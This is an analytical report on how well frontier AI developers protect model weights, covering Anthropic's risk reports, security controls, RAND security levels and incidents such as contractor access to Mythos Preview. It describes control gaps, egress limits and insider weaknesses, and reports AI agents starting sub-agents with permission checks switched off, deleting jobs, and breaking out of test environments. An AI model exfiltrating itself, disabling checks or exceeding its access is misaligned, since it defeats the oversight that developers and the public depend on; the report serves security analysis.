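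In the February report, Anthropic also relies on weight security to argue that Claude adds little to the danger from chemical and biological weapons. A criminal could get an unrestricted Claude by stealing the weights, which Anthropic thinks would be "very challenging" for most attackers, or by using a copy that someone else had stolen, stripped of its safeguards and shared. Anthropic considers the second route unlikely too, partly because the thief would have to make the model generally available without the company noticing and shutting it down. That reason is weak because Anthropic could press hosting companies to delete public copies, but it couldn't delete the ones people had already downloaded.

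### The ten controls

Both reports list the same ten security controls. Anthropic calls them notable, so there may be others. The table groups them by purpose and gives a rough judgement of how much each group would hinder two kinds of thief.

| Job | Controls | Hacker with a stolen password | Employee with permission to use the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check who is asking, and from where | Physical security keys; approved devices only; hourly re-login for powerful cloud accounts; refusal of requests from unapproved network locations | Probably stopped | Passes every check |
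| Involve a second person | A colleague approves access to the weights | Needs a convincing request | Needs a plausible reason |
| Restrict what software can run and reach | Only approved programs on staff devices; separation between more and less sensitive networks | Harder to run tools or move around | May lack a copying tool |
| Keep the files inside | Limits on outgoing data; a block on storing weights outside the company's own perimeter | Slowed or blocked | Slowed or blocked |
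| Raise the alarm | Central logs with automatic alerts for unusual activity | May be noticed | May be noticed, if the theft doesn't look like ordinary work |

Four of the ten controls check a person's identity, device or location, and an employee with permission passes all four in the normal course of work. This fits the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Against them, Anthropic has to rely on a colleague's judgement, the limits on copying and the alarms.

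In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary. The February report doesn't give the transfer speed the limits allow, so outsiders can't tell whether copying a model would take a thief hours or weeks. The ten controls also don't include the research tools Anthropic planned in 2024, which would let staff work without direct access to the weights.

In February Anthropic noted that it had withheld some details about one control, the second-person approval. In August it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, as ai.rud.is points out. The caveats presumably describe where a control doesn't apply or doesn't fully work, and Anthropic has good reason not to reveal that to thieves. But readers know only that at least six controls have caveats, not whether these are as minor as an exemption for a few old laptops or as serious as a research cluster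 with no limit on outgoing data. The increase from one to six could mean that the controls got worse, or that Anthropic examined them more closely, which is plausible given what it was doing that spring.

### The work between the two reports

In early April, weeks after the February report, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. The team had concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses", the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were running AI agents on a scale that older monitoring couldn't handle, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers and paused most new product features. Each team had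 to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic listed the results as improvements, but each also suggests that something was missing or incomplete in February. The company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so before April at least some of them presumably allowed it unless a rule blocked it. It also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but didn't say how many remain. The reduction in people with such access also shrinks the group of insiders that its standard excludes. Anthropic may have met its 2024 goal of ending standing high-level access to the weights while many accounts kept standing access to the machines around them.

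None of this work changed the list of controls, which has the same ten entries in August as in February. An outsider can't tell from such a list whether a company applies the controls to half its systems or all of them, so it would be a mistake to grade Anthropic by counting entries.

AI agents also complicate the idea of an insider. ai.rud.is describes a case from the August report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and staff found out when one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake but can't confirm it, because there is no record of what the agents did. It has since added controls that would very probably have prevented the case, though its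 after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who works on sensitive clusters.

There is no sign that these agents could reach any weights. But an agent working for an employee can have much of that employee's access, and Anthropic counts weight security among its defences against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wasn't convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from doing so.

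### Why Anthropic expects the task to get harder

In August Anthropic gave three reasons why protecting weights will become more difficult. One is that it keeps adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less developed security than others. In February it was already selling its best model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. If, for example, a thief has a 1 percent chance each year of getting the weights out of each of ten well-run sites, and the sites are independent, the chance of a theft somewhere is about 10 percent a year. Adding one site with a 20 percent chance raises the total to about 28 percent, so a company that needs computing power quickly can undo much of its security work by accepting one poorly secured data centre.

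Anthropic also thinks AI models are improving faster than defences, which would make motivated attackers more capable than companies can reliably handle. Defenders can use the same models, and Anthropic has used its own to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. It also held Mythos back from general release while it ran a project to secure critical software. Whether attackers gain more than defenders depends partly on how long companies take to fix a flaw after someone finds it, which can be months in a large company.

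Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days. If Anthropic is right that AI will give more groups this ability, the standard could cover fewer attackers over time without any change in its text. If fifty criminal groups gained the ability, Anthropic could still exclude only ten and defend against the other forty, or it could exclude every group that fits the description. It hasn't said which it would do.

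The remaining reason is that theft becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways to access its models. Stricter checks on customers and limits on service without stored records make it harder to use Claude unsupervised. Anthropic also summarises Claude's reasoning and rewrites some of the text it produces between steps, to hinder rivals who train their own models on Claude's answers. In August it described these measures as not yet highly robust, and it applied them only to Claude Fable 5, so rivals can still train on Claude's answers to some extent.

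This argument applies best to states and companies that need a model close to the best in the world. A criminal who can use Grok to help with hacking for an estimated $24 has little reason to steal Anthropic's weights. But the House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress depends on material extracted from American models, so if American developers stop the extraction, Chinese intelligence services will have more reason to try to steal the weights.

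In February, Anthropic's most capable model was one it sold. By August, it was heavily using "Model 2" internally, with no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't query, so they would have to break in to benefit from it. thezvi objected that Anthropic still protected its weights only to ASL-3, a standard that doesn't cover the states that would want Model 2 most.

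### What other developers have said

Google presented its 2025 claim of SL2 as an assurance, but the claim also implies major limits, because it does not cover crime syndicates, insiders or states. xAI implied far fewer limits when it said it could stop motivated non-state attackers.

OpenAI has mostly answered its critics by describing the problems as past. It was more candid about its Astra model. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. That concern is about the model's abilities rather than its security, but such abilities would make the model unusually valuable to a thief.

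These differences don't show that Anthropic is less secure than the others. Anthropic has voluntarily disclosed other embarrassing failures, including a case in April when contractors got access to an unreleased model, though not to its weights. thezvi had expected a set of mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to choose to disclose them all. Google and OpenAI may have had just as many failures that they haven't disclosed.

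### How much weight the concessions deserve

People usually trust an admission that hurts the person making it, but Anthropic both loses and gains by telling customers and investors that a foreign state could steal its main asset. If no private company can withstand a foreign intelligence service, there is a good case for government help. Listing the attackers its security isn't meant to stop also gives the company some legal protection. California can fine a large developer for violating its own safety framework, and a company that never promised to stop state hackers hasn't broken a promise if they succeed.

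In June 2026, in a paper setting out an "Advanced AI Framework", Anthropic (2026) argued for a policy under which developers would publish several kinds of safety document, including a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic's August report shows that a company can publish such a report, and a law requiring it would put its rivals in the same uncomfortable position.

The concession about states coincided with a retreat. Anthropic published its first risk report in the same month that it rewrote its policy, turning a requirement to protect against states into a recommendation. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The claim that no developer can stop such attackers makes the retreat look realistic, and perhaps it is. Anthropic still has goals for better security, including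 research projects aimed at unprecedented protection. GovAI notes that Anthropic says missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it but that they aren't hard commitments. By August, in thezvi's reading, it had made some marginal progress on these and related goals.

Anthropic's statement about other companies is less reliable than its statement about itself, because Anthropic can't inspect Google's servers and looks better if everyone else is equally exposed. The claim is probably still true, since nearly all the outside analysts who have used RAND's scale also place the industry below SL4. But it adds little to their assessments, and it is least certain for Google, which has had decades to build defences against foreign spies.

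The concession about insiders is more informative than the one about states. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company could withstand a determined state. A company that could might still claim weakness half the time, to win government help, and one that couldn't might admit it 60 percent of the time. An admission then lowers the outsider's estimate only to about 8 percent. Suppose the outsider also sees a 40 percent chance that the company could stop its own trusted staff. A company that could has little reason to deny it and might do so 5 percent of the time, while one that couldn't might admit it half the time. An admission then lowers the estimate to about 6 percent. The two cases differ in reality too, because outsiders already believed that states could steal from the developers, but their estimates of insider risk rested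 on guesses such as Dean's 1,000 people with access. Anthropic's admission shows that at least one company does have the weakness those guesses suggested.

A company can also be sincerely wrong about its own safeguards. From May 2025 until April 2026, people hired by outside firms to rate Claude's answers used it without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, about 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have caught, so Anthropic's reviewers never saw a warning. A later search of the stored conversations found no worrying misuse. But in February, while the fault was still active, Anthropic had rated the risk in this area "very low but not negligible", and in August it corrected that rating upward to "low".

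Something similar could happen with weights, for example if an administrator exempted a storage system from both the copying limits and the logs. Anthropic can report only the gaps it has found, so there may be more than it has acknowledged.

An outside reviewer could test some of this, but none has publicly done so for the weights. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's own agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't when thezvi wrote about it. Outside reviewers would probably have learned what the six caveats were.

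## Disclosed security incidents as evidence

Anthropic chose what to put in its risk reports, but three other security failures at leading developers became public through journalists' sources, in two cases, and an indictment, in the third. A hacker read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a Google engineer copied thousands of pages of confidential documents, and contractors used an Anthropic model without permission in April 2026. No theft of weights has been disclosed in any of these cases, but they are still evidence of who got past the defences and how long the public took to hear about it.

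### OpenAI's internal messages

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. Both claims come from two people familiar with the incident who spoke to the New York Times, whose story The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

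OpenAI's executives told staff about the break-in at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. The public did not find out until July 2024. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* (2024) reported that the executives had kept quiet because the hacker took no information about customers or partners. Fortune (2024) reported that they did not think the hacker had ties to a foreign government and did not alert the FBI. Some employees were more worried, and the break-in led Aschenbrenner to send his memo to the board.

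GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* describes the hacker as a private individual. On RAND's scale, one person working alone is an OC1 or OC2 attacker, so OpenAI's messaging system failed against someone SL2 is meant to stop. The breach doesn't show that security for the company's weights was below SL2, because the weights were stored elsewhere.

However, the conversations may help with a later attack on the weights. One former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone that the company's testers had found a way to copy weights off the servers undetected and had written about it on Slack. He gave no dates, so the hacker may not have read about this flaw. But when a company discusses its security weaknesses in internal messages, an intruder who can search those messages can find the weaknesses more easily.

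The description of the hacker also depends on OpenAI's investigation. A state can work through someone who looks like a private individual, and the FBI could not check at the time because OpenAI had not contacted it. If the hacker was working for a state, the incident is weaker evidence of poor security, since a state would have been much harder to keep out.

The executives' reason for staying silent would also have allowed OpenAI to keep a theft of model weights secret, because weights aren't information about customers or partners. The company might well have judged so large a loss differently, though.

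### Linwei Ding at Google

On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on all seven charges of trade secret theft and all seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury took three hours and that Ding wanted the documents for a start-up in China. He stole thousands of pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

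Information Age reported that the maximum penalty is 10 years in prison for each count of trade-secret theft and 15 for each count of espionage. Ding's actual sentence is unclear. *Ex-Google Software Engineer Sentenced For ‘Economic Espionage’* (Suresh, 2026) describes a conviction in its text, so the word "Sentenced" in its headline is poor evidence that a judge had set a term by March.

According to Suresh, the documents described Google's AI supercomputers, including their custom chips, networking systems and software platforms. Someone with this material could build better machines for training models, but would still have to train the models.

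Ding's case is the closest public example of the insider theft SL3 is supposed to stop, in which a single employee uses the access his job gives him. According to Information Age, he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, two weeks before he resigned. He was indicted about three months later. The authorities caught him only after he had the documents, and protection against theft has to work before then.

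This is evidence against Google's protection of documents in 2023, but much weaker evidence about its protection of weights. If each of 2,000 pages were a one-megabyte image, the whole collection would come to 2 gigabytes. An egress limit that made a 2-terabyte model take 23 days to copy out would let Ding's pages out in about half an hour. The case therefore neither refutes nor supports Dean's guess that Google might be at SL3 for weights.

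Since the May 2025 change, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard would cover an employee like Ding only if he had no access to systems that process weights and no state had compromised him. The second condition is hard to apply. The jury found that Ding meant to benefit China, but that doesn't establish that Chinese officials recruited or directed him, and it is unclear whether a volunteer counts as "state-compromised".

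### Contractors and Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because the model was unusually good at hacking, the company gave it only to a small group of organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, to help them find flaws in their own software. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). The report drew on documents from a person familiar with the matter, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

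Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had used information from an earlier leak at Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. The members reportedly used Mythos regularly but not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a vendor's systems. It had detected no breach beyond those systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

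Anthropic's August risk report contains a case that looks very similar. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling firms, who rate and annotate AI output, exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April, cut off access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

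The August case and the Bloomberg story almost certainly describe the same event, although neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects them. The model, the month and the vendor route match. So do the two weeks, since Bloomberg's story appeared on 21 April, exactly 14 days after 7 April. Two groups of contractors could in principle have done the same thing in the same fortnight, but Anthropic would then have had two cases to report, and the summaries of its report describe one.

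The accounts differ on some points. Bloomberg described a group that met in an online forum and included one known contractor, while Anthropic wrote of several contractors and mentioned no forum. Contractors could have shared the access with friends, or Anthropic may have counted only the people whose accounts it could trace. Bloomberg also reported that the group still had access, which seems to conflict with the 90 minutes. Both could be true if the tip came from Bloomberg's questions before publication, or if the group last used the access successfully a few hours before the story ran. Nobody has said publicly who gave the tip.

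The contractors used the model through the vendors' environment, not the service that ordinary customers use, and nobody reached customers' data. Because no weights left Anthropic, the company could disable the access and read the logs afterwards, neither of which is possible with a stolen copy. For two weeks, though, the group had access that a thief would want, because Mythos was running in that environment without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

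Contractors could also have collected Mythos's answers to train another model, which was thezvi's main worry. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers such an attempt successful only if it involves at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and really improves the other model. Over two weeks that is about 700 a day, too many for a few people typing but easy for a program. A program running at that rate should have stood out in the logs. Anthropic reviewed them and considered the risk from the incident low.

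On RAND's scale, the incident is indirect evidence about insider threats, because it involved contractors rather than Anthropic employees. The contractors had few resources, yet they got past the restrictions on Anthropic's most closely held model on or near the first day. Anthropic also conceded in August that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. This doesn't put the weights below SL3, because data-labelling firms have no evident need for access to them, but it weakens any estimate of insider risk that counts only a developer's own staff.

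### How the incidents came out

| Incident | Start | Time until public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messages | Early 2023 | Well over a year | Unnamed sources, through the New York Times |
| Ding's documents | Last known download in December 2023 | About three months | Federal prosecutors |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Two weeks | An unnamed source, through Bloomberg |

Someone other than the developer announced each of these cases first. Anthropic later gave its own account of the Mythos case, including details that embarrassed the company, but four months after the press reported it.

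The table includes only incidents that became public, so it doesn't show that incidents usually come out within a year or so. It would list the same three incidents whether three had occurred, a disclosure rate of 100 percent, or thirty, a rate of 10 percent.

The Mythos case gives some idea of how a developer notices trouble. Anthropic acted within 90 minutes of finding out, but the route had already been open for several weeks, and the company found out only because somebody told it. An undetected thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in two weeks at 1.7 megabytes per second. However, Anthropic presumably watches its weights much more closely than it watched its vendors' rating platforms. Anthropic says its plans from October 2024 included automated alerts for access to the weights and fake weights as bait. Bait works best against outsiders who are searching for the weights, since employees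 who use the real files every day know where they are.

The 2026 cases of AI agents leaving their test environments, including three that Anthropic reported on 30 July, are more relevant to containment than to theft, but they are a second example of slow detection. According to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, Anthropic began the review that uncovered its three cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed similar behaviour by its own models. After finding that the biological filters had been off on its rating platforms for eleven months, Anthropic wrote that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

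### What the lack of a disclosed weight theft shows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft was to become public.

Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone has stolen a frontier developer's weights, and a 20 percent chance that a theft would be both detected and published. In 100 possible histories that fit these beliefs, a theft happened in 30, and the public heard about it in 6. Since the public has heard of no theft, those 6 drop out, leaving 94 histories, 24 of them with an undisclosed theft. The outsider should now put the probability of a theft at 24/94, or about 26 percent. In general, if *p* is the starting belief and *d* is the chance of detection and publication, the updated probability is *p*(1 − *d*) /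 (1 − *pd*).

| Starting belief in a theft | *d* = 5% | *d* = 20% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 29% | 26% | 18% | 8% |
| 50% | 49% | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| 80% | 79% | 76% | 67% | 44% |

If *d* is 20 percent or less, a clean record lowers an outsider's estimate by less than six points, whatever the starting estimate. For someone who starts at 30 percent, *d* would have to be about 59 percent to halve the estimate. A person who trusts Gladstone's insiders, who said that states regularly steal weights, and a person who finds that claim far-fetched can therefore see the same clean record and still disagree almost as much as before.

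The argument therefore depends on *d*, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of publication. A *d* of 20 percent could come from a 40 percent chance that the company notices the theft and a 50 percent chance that the news gets out. Weight files are large, which is a reason to estimate a higher chance of detection for them than for documents like Ding's. OpenAI did not publicly disclose the 2023 intrusion into its messaging system, which is a reason to estimate a low chance of publication, though the story eventually leaked. Thefts also take time to become public. A theft at OpenAI in the spring of 2023 that followed the same course as the messaging intrusion would still have been secret a year later, so the absence of reported thefts today is very weak evidence about the past year.

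The value of *d* depends on the thief. To profit from a stolen model, a criminal has to sell it, publish it or demand a ransom, and each makes discovery likely. An intelligence service can use its copy in private for years. Suppose the outsider's 30 percent consists of a 10 percent chance of theft by criminals, with a *d* of 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance of theft by a state, with a *d* of 5 percent. If no theft is disclosed, the chance of a criminal theft falls to about 2 percent, while the chance of a state theft rises slightly, to 21 percent, because the lack of disclosure is mainly evidence against a criminal theft. The total falls to 23 percent, nearly all of it from state attackers, who begin at OC4.

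The absence of criminal thefts is only weak evidence that developers have reached SL3 unless criminals are likely to have tried. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be well or badly protected, that a serious criminal attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time against a well-protected developer and 70 percent against a badly protected one, and that every theft becomes public. If there is a 20 percent chance that anyone made such an attempt, the absence of thefts raises the probability of good protection from 50 percent to 53 percent. If the chance of an attempt is 90 percent, it raises the probability to 71 percent. Criminals who can get help with hacking from an easily jailbroken model may not have bothered to try stealing weights. The developers' records of attempts, which Khanna asked for in September 2026, are the best place to find out.

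## The December 2026 report on OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper got the grade from two unnamed people, and Reuters, whose account Daily Sabah carried, could not verify it. Earlier public estimates relied on conversations, published documents or guesswork, and none cited an assessment of a particular company.

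### What the grade means

RAND's SL3 is a test that a company passes or fails, so "at" and "just below" are opposite results. The sources may have meant that one company passes and the other doesn't, or they may have disagreed with each other. Most likely they meant that both companies have most of the SL3 protections and lack a few. The risk then depends largely on which protections are missing. Lacking only decoy systems leaves a company with one fewer way of noticing intruders, but if it lacks protection against its own researchers, hundreds of people may be able to take the weights.

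Some retellings were less precise. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, wrote "at or below Level 3", which would also fit a company at SL1. Gupta also took the grade to mean that the companies can deter cybercriminals and other non-state attackers. That would be true at SL3, but by RAND's definition a company just below SL3 probably can't stop crime syndicates, insiders or both. Gupta's explanation doesn't mention insiders, so a reader could conclude that only foreign states threaten the two companies' weights.

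The Financial Times reported a weakness and did not allege a theft. The Greek business site Newmoney explicitly described the grade as an estimate of how well the systems would resist an attack. But a headline in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, called the risk of a Chinese break-in high. RAND's levels alone don't support that claim, because they don't measure how likely anyone is to attempt a break-in.

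### What is missing about the assessments

None of the news outlets that summarised the report said who the assessors were, when they did the work, which systems they examined or what access they had. Each of these details could affect how far readers can rely on the grade.

If the companies assessed themselves, or paid outside testers to do it, the assessors could have seen logs and settings that no outsider sees, and what the two sources leaked would be close to an admission by the companies. A government agency might know a lot about Chinese hackers but little about OpenAI's servers. If a policy institute worked from public documents and interviews, the "assessments" are estimates of the same kind as Dean's and Bearman's, and the two sources may only have read them.

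The date of the assessment matters because both companies moved engineers to security work during 2026, Anthropic from April and OpenAI in August. An assessment from November would be more worrying than one from March, before these moves, because it would mean that neither company had clearly reached SL3 even after the extra work.

### Brianna Rosen's judgement

The most definite statement came from Brianna Rosen, who told the Financial Times that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what it takes to stop a state as capable as China. Rosen directs research on frontier security at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and previously worked at the White House National Security Council and in the Office of the Vice President, according to IAPS's *Brianna Rosen*. Gupta says that Rosen has studied the companies' security practices but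 doesn't explain how.

Her published work doesn't fill that gap. In *After Mythos*, a May 2026 policy memo, Rosen and Covino wrote that most frontier companies' security left them vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. They gave no RAND level, named no company as weak and offered no evidence for the sentence, which introduces recommendations to the White House. IAPS's later publications, up to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cover subjects such as decoys for catching rogue AI agents and contracts for outside evaluators, but none rates the security of OpenAI or Anthropic.

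The memo is hard to reconcile with Bearman's essay from the same month, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which put frontier companies at roughly SL3. A company at that level shouldn't be vulnerable to highly capable criminals. Bearman works in the institute's Frontier Security team, according to Just Security's *Theo Bearman*, and Rosen directs research in that field. The two may have disagreed, or they may have been writing loosely, since neither was trying to measure anything. Rosen and Covino's "most" could also have left out the best-protected companies. In December, though, Rosen applied the lower judgement to OpenAI and Anthropic, which outsiders usually count among the better protected.

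Rosen could have reached her conclusion about Anthropic from public documents alone. SL3 requires a company to reliably stop sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic had conceded in August that it couldn't. OpenAI has published no comparable list of the attackers it can't stop, so Rosen probably relied on something else for that company, perhaps conversations with people there or an inference from the failures that came to light during 2026.

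### Anne Neuberger's call for requirements

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers "could do a lot more" and "should frankly be required to". She also saw a large gap between the dangers the companies describe in public and what they spend to protect themselves, according to Newmoney.

Neuberger once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and breaks codes for the United States, so she is better placed than almost anyone in this debate to say what a state's hackers can do. But in the quoted remarks she gave no security level and claimed no knowledge of either company's systems. Her remarks support the view that the companies are underprotected against states, which few people dispute, but they don't show whether the companies have reached SL3.

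### The companies' replies

Anthropic told the newspaper that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, including in recent months. It said that defending the most powerful models against states was a matter of national security and that companies and governments had to keep cooperating on it. OpenAI said that protecting its weights was among its highest priorities, and that it used several layers of defence and was using its own most advanced AI systems against increasingly complex threats. A second Greek account, Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, gives both replies in much the same terms.

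According to the reporting, neither company denied the grade or offered a different one. This is only limited evidence of their actual security, because companies have reason to talk about effort whatever their real level. Claiming to be at SL3 would invite journalists and hackers to test the claim, and admitting to falling short would alarm customers. Anthropic had an extra reason to be careful because, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* noted, it had recently sold shares to the public for the first time.

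The only specific measure in either reply is OpenAI's use of its own AI for defense. A model can read far more access logs than a security team can, and it can search the company's code for flaws before an intruder finds them. But it needs wide access to do this, and in July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. Whether AI makes OpenAI's weights safer depends partly on what the defending agents are allowed to access, which the company didn't describe.

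### The costs

Rosen said stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. According to World Journal, these steps would slow improvements to models, weaken the companies' competitive position and carry a real economic cost. Security experts also blamed the lack of government involvement.

RAND called for reducing the number of people with access to model weights at SL3 on its scale. Systems with no outside connection appear in the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, two levels higher. A company just below SL3 could therefore cut access to its weights this year without building an isolated data centre. When companies and their critics discuss both steps as one expensive project to keep out China, cutting access can look as hard as isolating systems, even though it is cheaper.

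Nobody quoted in the coverage put a figure on the costs. Rosen and Covino's memo recommends that the government and industry run a small pilot, in which a model would answer requests under advanced protections, to find out whether this is feasible and how much it costs. This suggests that nobody knows the costs well. Lack of money is unlikely to be an obstacle. Bearman pointed out that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and he thought the companies could afford security research themselves. He was more worried about the staff who would have to work under tighter rules, and proposed that companies survey them on how the rules would affect them.

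Neuberger's proposal directly addresses developers' fear of falling behind rivals, because a legal requirement would slow all the American developers at once, though not Chinese ones. Rosen emphasised government help through classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, and in May she and Covino had proposed that the NSA offer developers voluntary help detecting threats. Such help would do little about the race between companies, since a developer can know exactly which Chinese group is trying to steal its weights and still decide that restricting its researchers would slow it down too much.

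### The NSA's warning that week

On 2 December, two days before the report came out, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems now in use, *Feds* reports (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break the encryption that protects much of today's data.

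Gupta wrote that US officials had attributed the discoveries to OpenAI and Anthropic and described them as software that could break some encryption. The officials don't appear to have gone that far. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that an official declined to name the companies and that it was unclear how significant the findings were. Anthropic had published a theoretical finding on encryption that Monday, but the official said the NSA's warning concerned a different one. Either company may have been among those that came forward, but no official has confirmed it.

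The warning does make theft more attractive. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. An intelligence service with years of stored messages could use a code-breaking method as soon as it got one. It might therefore treat a developer as a top-priority target, which would put the operation at OC5, two classes above the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop.

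The SL3 grade, however, covers weights, and a thief may not need them. A written method for breaking a cipher could fit in a short document, and an egress limit would not stop anyone from stealing it. A company could reach SL4 for its weights and still have the discovery stolen through one researcher's email account. The weights still matter indirectly, because a state that stole the model behind a discovery could ask it to find the method again.

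### Whether the report is new evidence

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and others that year put OpenAI at SL2 or slightly above. The December 2026 grade is between half a level and a full level higher. The rise could reflect real progress, since both companies say they have strengthened their defences, or a change of assessors, since nobody is known to have assessed the same company in the same way at both dates. Dean forecast that the leading American company would be at level 3.3 by December 2026, slightly above the level the newspaper's sources described.

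The sources may also belong to the small community that produced the earlier estimates. Rosen and Bearman, who are both from one institute, made two of the 2026 judgements. The two unnamed sources could be staff at the developers, officials or researchers who know Rosen's work. Several people can publicly repeat a grade that originally came from one person.

Three assessments are stronger evidence if they were made independently. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be above or below the SL3 line, and that a well-informed person is twice as likely to say "below" when it is below as when it is above. If three people judged independently and all said "below", the reader's estimate of the probability that the company is below would rise from 50 percent to 89 percent. If all three were repeating a single judgement, it would rise only to 67 percent. The actual evidence is weaker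 still, because the unnamed sources said "at or just below" and only Rosen said plainly that the companies fell short.

The report adds more about OpenAI than about Anthropic, which had already published the weakness that keeps it from SL3. Until December, outsiders' information about OpenAI's security came from Saunders's testimony about flaws from 2024 or earlier, Reuters's sources on carelessness with internal tools, and a security standard too vague to compare with RAND's levels. A rating near SL3 would be somewhat better news than those accounts suggest, if the assessor had seen OpenAI's systems.

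On the day the report appeared, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems. He was talking about what models can do and how safe they are, and Daily Sabah doesn't present his remarks as a response to the Financial Times. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is reported to have offered to publish an assessment of how it protects its weights.

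## What outsiders cannot see and what an audit would show

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how government could regulate AI companies' security, includes the questions prepared for people in the industry. One was which of RAND's security levels the company had implemented. The study's summary and conclusion don't give an answer for any developer. Those who answered probably did so in confidence, and confidentiality keeps most good evidence on this subject out of public view.

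### Why published controls don't establish a level

A company's security level depends on which protections it lacks, but companies mostly publish the ones they have. RAND listed 38 ways of getting closer to the weights. Suppose a company has a 98 percent chance of having closed each one against the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, independently of the others. The chance that it has closed all 38 is 0.98 to the 38th power, or 46 percent. If it then proves that it has closed ten of them, the chance rises only to 57 percent, because the other 28 remain uncertain. In practice the proof would raise the chance somewhat more, since a company that is careful about ten routes is probably careful about others.

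Averaging the security levels doesn't help either. If a company protects nine routes to SL4 and a tenth to SL2, the average is 3.8, but a crime syndicate that finds the tenth route may get the weights.

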